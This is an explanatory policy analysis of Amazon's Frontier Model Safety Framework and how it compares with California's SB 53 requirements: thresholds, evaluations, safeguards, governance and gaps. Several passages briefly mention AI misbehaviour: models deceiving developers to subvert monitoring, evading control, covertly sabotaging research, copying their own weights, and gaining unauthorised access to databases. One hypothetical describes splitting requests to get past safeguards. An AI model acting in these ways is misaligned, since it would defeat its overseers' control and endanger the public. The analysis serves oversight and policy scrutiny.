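# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework under California's SB 53

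## What Amazon committed to in February 2025

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is an eight-page policy on the most dangerous things an AI model might help someone do. In it, Amazon names three kinds of dangerous ability, describes how it will test its most capable models for them, and promises not to deploy a model that has reached one of them without appropriate safeguards. Amazon published the framework in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris, though no law required it to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the law's central clause. It requires a large frontier developer to write such a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, so the framework's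 exact wording and omissions have consequences for the developer.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. Amazon's framework uses the term without defining it. Amazon calls its own models Nova and offers them through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which markets them to companies mainly on cost and reliability (AWS, *Amazon Nova Foundation Models*). According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), Nova Premier, the most capable Nova model in mid-2025, processes text, images and video. Amazon (2025) announced four more Nova models that December. The framework covers only frontier models "developed by Amazon", so it excludes other companies' models, even those AWS sells access to.

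### The Seoul commitments

Some companies wrote such policies before any government asked for them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon belongs, Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023. The wider push came at the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies, including Amazon, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy.

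The full text, held in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asked each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do when a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

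These promises were not legally binding, as AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) noted at the time. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said the company was "proud to endorse" them, and Amazon describes its framework as consistent with that endorsement.

### Three Critical Capability Thresholds

Amazon set three limits, which it calls Critical Capability Thresholds. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research and development. The CBRN and cyber thresholds both depend on "material uplift", meaning that a person can do substantially more with the model than they could with published research and existing tools such as internet search.

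For CBRN weapons, the threshold assumes a user with no expertise in the subject. A model crosses it when it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable such a person to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that gets a novice through only part of the laboratory work stays below the threshold. On a literal reading, a model that greatly helps a trained virologist but cannot guide a beginner through the whole process also stays below it. Other companies' policies, as METR quoted them in December 2025, were broader. Microsoft's counted meaningful help to a PhD-level expert working on a novel weapon. Anthropic's covered models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, a much weaker requirement than enabling reliable production.

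Amazon puts no number on "material". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but still counted the phrase as a relative strength because it at least points towards something measurable. The baseline is a harder problem because it moves. Amazon compares its model with whatever is publicly available, and does not state whether another company's AI model counts as an existing tool. If it does, the baseline rises each time a rival releases something stronger. OpenAI addressed this in its biological and chemical threshold by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a fixed baseline can hold a careful developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that a moving one invites "risk creep", in which each small step looks harmless compared with the last.

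The cyber threshold assumes a more able user, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive techniques. A model meets it if it gives that person enough help both to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate developing and exploiting them. A model that only speeds up attacks through publicly known flaws would not meet the threshold.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a paper by Amazon staff (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), is inconsistent about how skilled the assumed user is. It defines the cyber threshold at one point by what a "non-expert" could do, but a few pages later it refers to "moderately skilled actors", which matches the 2025 text. A model must do far more to help a non-expert produce a working new exploit than to help a security student. A tester who took "non-expert" literally would therefore pass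 more capable models.

A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development when it can replace human researchers, "fully automating" the work from initial research to release, and the resulting frontier models would pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on enhanced CBRN weapons or methods of cyberattack. The threshold does not depend on uplift to a user or a comparison with public tools. It appears to be the highest of the three, since a model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research while people steered the rest would not meet it, even if it doubled the pace of progress. The policies that METR collected include much lower thresholds. Anthropic's was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's "High" level was the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

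Stelling and colleagues also criticise Amazon for setting a single threshold in each domain, while other companies have graded levels. Amazon therefore has no intermediate level at which a model approaching the threshold would automatically trigger stronger precautions.

### From the first test to the deployment decision

Amazon promises to evaluate models during training and before deployment, and to test a deployed model again before any major update that could meaningfully raise its abilities. The first step is a maximal capability evaluation, which looks for the outer limit of what a model can do in a dangerous domain. Amazon's footnotes cite the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* for terminology. In that brief, testers normally examine the model after its developers have trained it to follow instructions and before they add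 guardrails, since refusals can hide what it can do. Testers may train the model further, refine their prompts, or connect it to scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. They are also supposed to have a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer abusing the service or a thief with the model but little computing power.

The evidence comes from several methods:

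- **Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring, which allow a comparison between one model and another. For Nova Premier, Krishna and colleagues used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and forty "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break a system to recover a hidden string.
- **Expert red teaming** puts specialists in the attacker's place. Amazon uses both its own staff and outside firms, and brings in academics where a risk demands specialist knowledge.
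- **Uplift studies** are controlled trials on people. In the Frontier Model Forum's biology example, one group has the AI model and another has only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference in their success estimates the risk that the model adds.

Of these, the uplift study comes closest to what the CBRN and cyber thresholds describe, because it measures how much more a person can do with the model than with public resources alone. A benchmark score is a proxy, because a model can answer questions about growing a pathogen without being able to help a beginner grow it. Amazon accepts that a single evaluation will usually not be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it commits to using a range of methods. But it does not promise an uplift study for every model or specify what result would count as crossing a threshold.

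If the maximal capability evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it until it has added appropriate safeguards. A safeguards evaluation then tests the model with those protections in place to establish whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risk. The framework's one example of success is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". It gives no figure for how often an attack must work to count as "reliable", though a filter that an attacker beats once in ten thousand attempts would presumably pass and one that fails every second time would not. Senior leaders review the safeguards evaluation before they decide whether to launch. If the protections prove inadequate, Amazon delays deployment until it has better ones.

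### The safeguards

Amazon divides its protections into safety measures, meant to stop users from drawing out a dangerous ability, and security measures, meant to stop anyone from stealing the model or tampering with its guardrails.

Amazon first reviews the training data to remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. In alignment training, developers then show the model examples of good responses and adjust it using human feedback, with domain experts helping to supply the material. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the system for the text-producing Nova models filters the user's prompt, generates a response, and filters the response before returning it. Under the framework, the filters may block a passage or rewrite it to make it safe. Amazon also trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, which customers might otherwise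 use to remove a model's refusals. Its incident procedures include fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the protections.

The main asset to secure is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A thief who has the weights can run the model without Amazon's filters and try to undo its alignment training. Amazon encrypts the weights and the intermediate versions saved during training, and runs training on isolated networks. Engineers must belong to a restricted permission group and use a hardware security token to reach them. An appendix of about three pages adds company-wide controls, including background checks, monitoring for insider threats, two-person approval of code changes and mathematical proofs that critical security software behaves as specified. Stelling and colleagues praised this part of the document in particular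 and found the use of formal proofs unique among the twelve companies they assessed.

The framework describes Amazon's existing protections in much more detail than those it would add for a model that crosses a threshold. It presents the safety measures as examples of "current" mitigations and the appendix as a summary of "existing baseline" controls. Amazon therefore already had these protections in place in February 2025, when it had announced no model above a threshold. For models that do cross one, the appendix mentions more advanced security approaches that were still being designed, but does not describe them.

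### When the safeguards fail

Suppose Amazon trains a new Nova model and runs an uplift study on it. One group of recent computing graduates gets the model, and a second group gets web search and the usual public tools. The graduates with the model discover unknown flaws in widely used software and build programs that exploit them automatically, while the second group manages nothing similar. The model has crossed the cyber threshold. Amazon's developers train it to refuse such requests and tighten the filters. In the safeguards evaluation, red teamers still get working exploits most of the time by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests.

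Under the framework, Amazon may not deploy the model until it has "identified and implemented appropriate additional safeguards", and there is no deadline after which Amazon may deploy it without them.

While a model over a threshold awaits safeguards, nothing in the eight-page framework requires Amazon to stop training it or to keep its own engineers from using it. Amazon never defines "deploy", but it writes in one passage that a model over a threshold will not be "publicly deployed" without mitigation, and in another that models may not be "publicly released" without safeguards. Someone could argue that giving the model to thousands of employees is also a deployment, but the word "publicly" suggests otherwise. It is also unclear whether a private preview for selected customers would count. The framework does cover some of development, since Amazon tests during training, protects unfinished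 models and says the document will guide development decisions as well as launches, but none of this obliges it to stop. Krishna and colleagues, writing from inside Amazon about Nova Premier, likewise understood the consequence of crossing a threshold as more safeguards "or a pause in deployment".

A rule that covers only deployment is defensible for the CBRN and cyber thresholds. The harm Amazon has in mind there requires a malicious user, and a model kept inside the company gives outsiders no uplift as long as its security holds and its staff are trustworthy. This defence does not work for automated AI research. A model that can replace a developer's researchers could help build a more dangerous successor inside the company, and withholding the model from the public would not prevent that.

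The Seoul commitments that Amazon endorsed include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated. The framework that Amazon wrote to honour them omits the promise on development. METR's comparison lists Amazon among nine companies whose policies contain conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. Microsoft, by contrast, committed to pausing both if it met a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate.

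## What SB 53 requires from January 2026, and whether it covers Amazon

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework breaks state law. The law does not forbid any company from training or releasing a model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics of that bill objected to new liability for harms caused by AI and to mandatory shutdown capabilities. SB 53 lets companies decide what their safety rules contain. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits of some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

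The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

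### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

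- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition narrows the cyber category a good deal. It seems to exclude a hacker who takes advice from a model but runs the attack personally, however great the damage. Amazon's own cyber threshold, however, concerns such hackers.

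The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under the law, a developer therefore cannot discount a danger on the ground that a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. Amazon's framework leaves that question open.

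### What a frontier AI framework must describe

Section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, in several tiers if the developer wishes, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
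3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
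7. securing the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that ensures the company carries out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

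The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten items. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company can much more easily argue that it kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to run a particular test by a particular date.

Internal use appears in the fourth and tenth items because the law treats it separately from deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to the developer's own employees is therefore not deployment, but previewing it for selected customers normally would be.

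A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may leave the framework unchanged after a review. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe this as a duty to update every year, which is stricter than the text. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Reports to the public and the state

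A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all this in a model card, the technical description that companies often publish with a model.

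A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot directly check whether a company has filed any.

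The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

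A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead.

This bar is high enough that if thieves copied all the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a reportable incident. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that earlier drafts required more reporting, and that the lighter duty may leave governments with less information for preventing later harms. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

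### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

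The law also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

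However, SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law protects reports of legal violations, so the engineer would have weaker protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule.

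Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, don't report an incident or don't comply with their own framework. The act has no rule for counting violations. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that passed the legislature in June 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Amazon takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a single fine under SB 53 would have little effect on its finances, and the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more.

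### How the law counts computing power

With that revenue, Amazon passes the $500 million line easily. Whether it is a large frontier developer depends on computing power.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. No single stage exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The compliance guide in JD Supra's *California SB 53* therefore advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute for each.

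A company can become a frontier developer before it finishes training a frontier model. The definition covers a person who has "initiated the training" of one and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the law's threshold. An unannounced training run could therefore bring Amazon under the law even if every Nova model on sale fell below it. Withdrawing a model may not end coverage, since the definition also includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. AWS's *Nova Premier* page for its European cloud gives 14 September 2026 as that model's end-of-life date, but if Nova Premier did exceed the threshold, Amazon could still be covered after that date for having trained it.

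Amazon does not publish the training compute figure that would settle whether SB 53 covers it. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records Amazon's reply to a question about compute for the final training run: "We do not disclose compute values publicly." Amazon gave the same answer about Nova Premier's total compute, including experiments, and did not disclose how long training took. It said it trained the Nova family on its own Trainium1 chips and Nvidia's A100 and H100, but not how many it used.

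Nobody outside Amazon can calculate the training compute without knowing the number of chips and the duration of the run. As a rough guide, an H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, about 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. Amazon can surely afford such a run, which makes coverage plausible but isn't evidence that one took place. Even a company that the law covers need not reveal the figure, because transparency reports don't have to include training compute.

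### Other companies' models

Amazon sells access to other developers' models through AWS and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Neither activity makes Amazon a frontier developer, because the definition applies to the person who trained the model. On the most natural reading, fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not be enough either, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

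Amazon's investment in Anthropic could matter only if it made Anthropic an "affiliate", which the act defines as a person who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A minority stake without control does not make a company an affiliate. The act also counts affiliates only when adding up revenue. This would stop Amazon from avoiding the $500 million threshold by training Nova in a small subsidiary, but it would not attribute Anthropic's training runs to Amazon even if Anthropic were an affiliate.

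### How many models pass the line

Analysts disagree about how many models the law covers. Brookings states that no current model meets the threshold, which it calls "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. Brookings can be right only if that estimate is at least a hundred times too high, which is hard to believe.

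Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft but not Amazon. If no model had crossed the compute threshold, those companies could be covered only through training runs still in progress. Amazon's absence from the list is weak evidence that it isn't covered, since Brookings gives the five names as examples.

Epoch AI expected the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to grow to about 30 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Such counts now look less reliable, because *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of their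 training compute had typically been too high. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so these models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

That is awkward for a law aimed at the most capable systems. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models, released or in training, is above the compute threshold, but the law does not require it to publish transparency reports for models below the threshold. Benchmark scores cannot settle whether the law covers Amazon, because a Nova model could rival the best models of 2026 and still have been trained with too little compute to qualify.

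### Who may redraw the line

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department cannot make the changes itself. The final bill dropped a power for the attorney general to make rules on the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so any change needs the legislature.

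*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that early choices, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It defends the law's design as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy but waiting leaves the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The account is sympathetic, as Singer also helped to write the state policy report on which the law draws. Still, *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

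Verification is hard when a company's coverage depends on a number it does not disclose. Newsom's administration has since proposed to rely less on the companies. Recommendations announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature enacted baseline standards that broad, Amazon would have to meet them whether or not any Nova model had passed 10^26 operations.

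## What Amazon's site shows for 2026, compared with the 2025 text and the law

If SB 53 covers Amazon, the company has needed a compliant framework on its website since 1 January 2026. Web and news searches in December 2026 turned up no version later than February 2025. The searches did not include archived copies or every AWS policy page, so a later version may exist.

Other documents suggest that the 2025 text was still in use when the law took effect. Amazon's Hiroshima transparency report, which the OECD hosts, dates from 31 October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53. It answers most questions about risk and security by referring to sections of the framework, and its answers on governance and incidents do not mention SB 53. The report's PDF links to a copy of the framework on Amazon's science site. The file name ends in "final-2-9", presumably for 9 February. According to a California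 Legislature analysis, the law requires a covered company to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously", and it is debatable whether a PDF on a research site is conspicuous enough.

The Nova 2.0 Lite paper is better evidence because it is dated 27 January 2026, almost four weeks after the law came into force. Krishna and colleagues describe the framework as the one Amazon published for the Paris summit, say the duty to test every release comes from the commitments made there, and test for the same three kinds of dangerous ability. However, they may have written most of the paper in 2025, and it cannot show what Amazon did later in 2026.

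Krishna and colleagues give a new reason to worry about automated AI research, which is that accelerated research cycles, if misaligned, could allow "covert sabotage". They present this as a hazard the framework recognises, but the 2025 text does not mention sabotage by a model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Amazon's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Amazon's absence from this list is only weak evidence that it made no similar update, because the list comes from a summary of highlights that doesn't cover the whole industry.

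### Amazon's public statements in 2026

Amazon commented on AI safety at least twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, after executives at leading laboratories argued for slowing down, a spokesperson said that Amazon did not see "a choice between progress and safety". Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company wanted laboratories to release models only once they were safe and fully tested, but did not call for a slowdown. A longer Chinese version of the statement, in IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), adds that Amazon expected the industry to work with governments on suitable protections, but does not mention a new framework.

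This position fits the 2025 text, which restricts deployment but not development.

On 23 November Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, published a 1,300-word blog post on the subject. He wrote that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). He thinks a company earns trust by engineering its systems so that it controls the outcome whatever is running inside them. According to the headline of a second report (Moore, 2026, *Get the foundation right*), Garman warned against relying on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. Newsom's administration had proposed its emergency shutdown power five days earlier.

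Garman has a point, since a promise to keep weights secure is worth little if the security is poor. But outsiders can rarely inspect a company's engineering. SB 53 relies on written promises because the state can compare a company's conduct with them and sue if it falls short.

### Who decides whether to launch

In the last part of the 2025 text, Amazon places the framework within a company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program, which is meant to let the whole company see what the framework requires and whether teams follow it. In the Hiroshima report, Amazon describes a central governance team that works with responsible-AI teams across the company. Those teams write requirements for the people who build AI products and assess their progress. The company-wide reach is useful because Amazon develops models both in AWS and in a separate artificial general intelligence unit, as Reuters noted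 in September.

Amazon reviews the results of both of its evaluations as part of every frontier model's launch process. If a model exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold, the team that evaluated it must report this to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president responsible for the model's developers.

Senior leadership then reviews the plan for mitigating the risk, including how Amazon will measure the mitigations and gain assurance that they work, and must approve the mitigations before deployment. It also reviews the safeguards evaluation report as part of a "go/no-go decision" on the launch.

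This assigns responsibility more clearly than a bare promise to act responsibly, but the senior vice president who receives the report runs the team that built the model and presumably wants to launch it. The security officer and the lawyers provide a check, but they are also Amazon employees, and Amazon gives no role to its board or any outside body. Amazon also does not specify which senior leaders make the final decision or what happens if they disagree. The Future of Life Institute criticises other companies' newer frameworks for sometimes lacking clear decision authority, and a milder form of that criticism applies to Amazon's text.

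The duty to report also starts late, only once a model has crossed the threshold. An uplift study might find that novices using a model completed nine-tenths of the steps towards a biological weapon and failed at the last. The staff conducting the launch review would see that result, but the framework would not require the testers to alert the three officers.

### Disclosure and yearly review

Amazon promises to publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security" when it launches a frontier model. The information will appear in the model's documentation, for example in a service card, where AWS describes a model's capabilities and limitations. Amazon does not commit to publishing scores or describing its methods. It could arguably keep the promise with a short paragraph reporting that it had tested the model and found it below every threshold.

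SB 53 requires transparency reports to contain more than that. But Amazon's promise covers more models than the law does, because it applies to every frontier model the company launches, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Krishna and colleagues also promised to publish safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available.

Amazon calls the framework a "living document" and promises to revisit it at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. It says it will update the text "as necessary" after a review, and also when there are significant technological developments. A review that changed nothing would therefore fulfill the promise and leave no public trace. The document has no version number or record of changes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind number their policies, which makes revisions easier to follow. METR's list from December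 2025 shows Anthropic's at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0.

SB 53 would not require an update either, but a covered company would have to publicly justify any material change. Amazon does not promise in its text to explain revisions.

Amazon does not define "significant technological development", but some events in 2026 may qualify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, and cite models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Exploiting unknown vulnerabilities is close to what Amazon's cyber threshold describes. Gaining unauthorised access can involve a model acting on its own, for which the 2025 text has no threshold.

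### The 2025 text against the law's ten items

Amazon wrote its framework seven months before SB 53 became law, so the two are unlikely to match perfectly. The law also requires very little depth, and a California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The table therefore records whether Amazon's text addresses a matter at all, not whether its approach is good.

| What the law asks a framework to describe | What Amazon's 2025 text contains | Coverage |
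|---|---|---|
| Use of standards and best practices | Cites the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum, and mentions work with the US standards agency NIST, but barely explains how these shape its tests | Partial |
| Capability thresholds | Three thresholds, with one level each and none for a model that evades control | Good, with a gap |
| Mitigations | Many current protections, with little on what Amazon would add above a threshold | Good |
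| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Leadership approves deployment; no review before internal use | Half |
| Third-party assessment | Outside red teamers test models; no commitment to an outside assessment of the safeguards | Partial |
| Updates to the framework | Yearly review, and new tests before major model updates | Good |
| Security of unreleased weights | Detailed controls against outsiders and insiders | Strong |
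| Critical safety incidents | One sentence on AI safety incidents, with more on ordinary security incidents | Thin |
| Internal governance | Company-wide program, named recipients of reports, leadership approval | Good |
| Risk from internal use, including evasion of oversight | Nothing specific | None |

The last row shows the most serious omission. Amazon writes that it will use the framework to guide development, and it has a threshold for automated AI research, but it does not discuss the risks of its own engineers using a powerful model.

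Amazon designed some of its existing controls, such as two-person approval of code changes and limiting engineers to the access they need, with human employees and intruders in mind. These controls could also restrain an AI agent that tried to copy its own weights or alter the software that monitors it. But Amazon would have to give the agent its own restricted permissions and prevent it from approving its own changes, which the framework does not address. Garman recommended this kind of engineering in November, so Amazon might find it easy to add to the framework.

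Amazon's use of third-party assessment appears to go further in practice than its 2025 framework promises. The outside red teamers in the 2025 text cover part of what the law requires Amazon to address, but Amazon does not say that outsiders will judge whether its safeguards are effective. Yet for Nova 2.0 Lite, Krishna and colleagues report that METR and a firm called Nemesys Insights reviewed test sets, scoring rubrics and other material, each in its own field. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* also includes review by outside experts among the company's methods for assessing frontier risks. Under SB 53, however, the state can enforce only what is in the framework, and Amazon could stop hiring METR without breaking any promise in the 2025 text.

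The framework covers conventional security incidents in much more detail than AI safety incidents, which get one sentence. It describes response teams on duty around the clock in four operations centres, so Amazon would probably notice an outsider stealing weights. The law's critical safety incidents also include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The framework doesn't explain how Amazon would recognise either. The Hiroshima report mentions procedures for triage, escalation and validation, but is no more specific about these cases.

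The 2025 text also has nothing about reporting incidents to California. This omission differs from the other gaps because the law requires reporting regardless of what the framework contains.

Amazon could probably close these gaps in a few pages at most, depending on how much detail California comes to expect. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so Amazon may have to satisfy more than one state.

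### Open weights

The 2025 text is even harder to apply to a newer product, Ergo. Amazon (2026) introduced it on 1 December 2026 and calls it a frontier model for software engineering and work by AI agents. Amazon released the weights, so customers can run the model on their own hardware and train it further on their own data.

Much of the protection in the framework assumes that Amazon keeps the model's weights private. Amazon can filter dangerous requests and answers because every request passes through its servers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. Encryption and restricted access cannot protect weights that anyone may download. If somebody finds a jailbreak, Amazon can publish a repaired version but cannot recall the old one. The remaining protections for a downloadable model are the removal of dangerous material from its training data, its training to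 refuse harmful requests, and its resistance to malicious fine-tuning.

The maximal capability evaluation therefore matters far more for an open model. The missing filters matter less if Amazon finds that the model is well below every threshold even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, but if that finding is wrong, few other safeguards remain. A cautious framework might require a wider safety margin before Amazon releases any weights, or require testers to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The 2025 text has no separate rule for open weights, and its commitment to retest a deployed model before a major update cannot cover updates that other people make.

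Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, so if Ergo is above the law's compute threshold, Amazon had to publish a transparency report by the time it released Ergo's weights.

### One document or two

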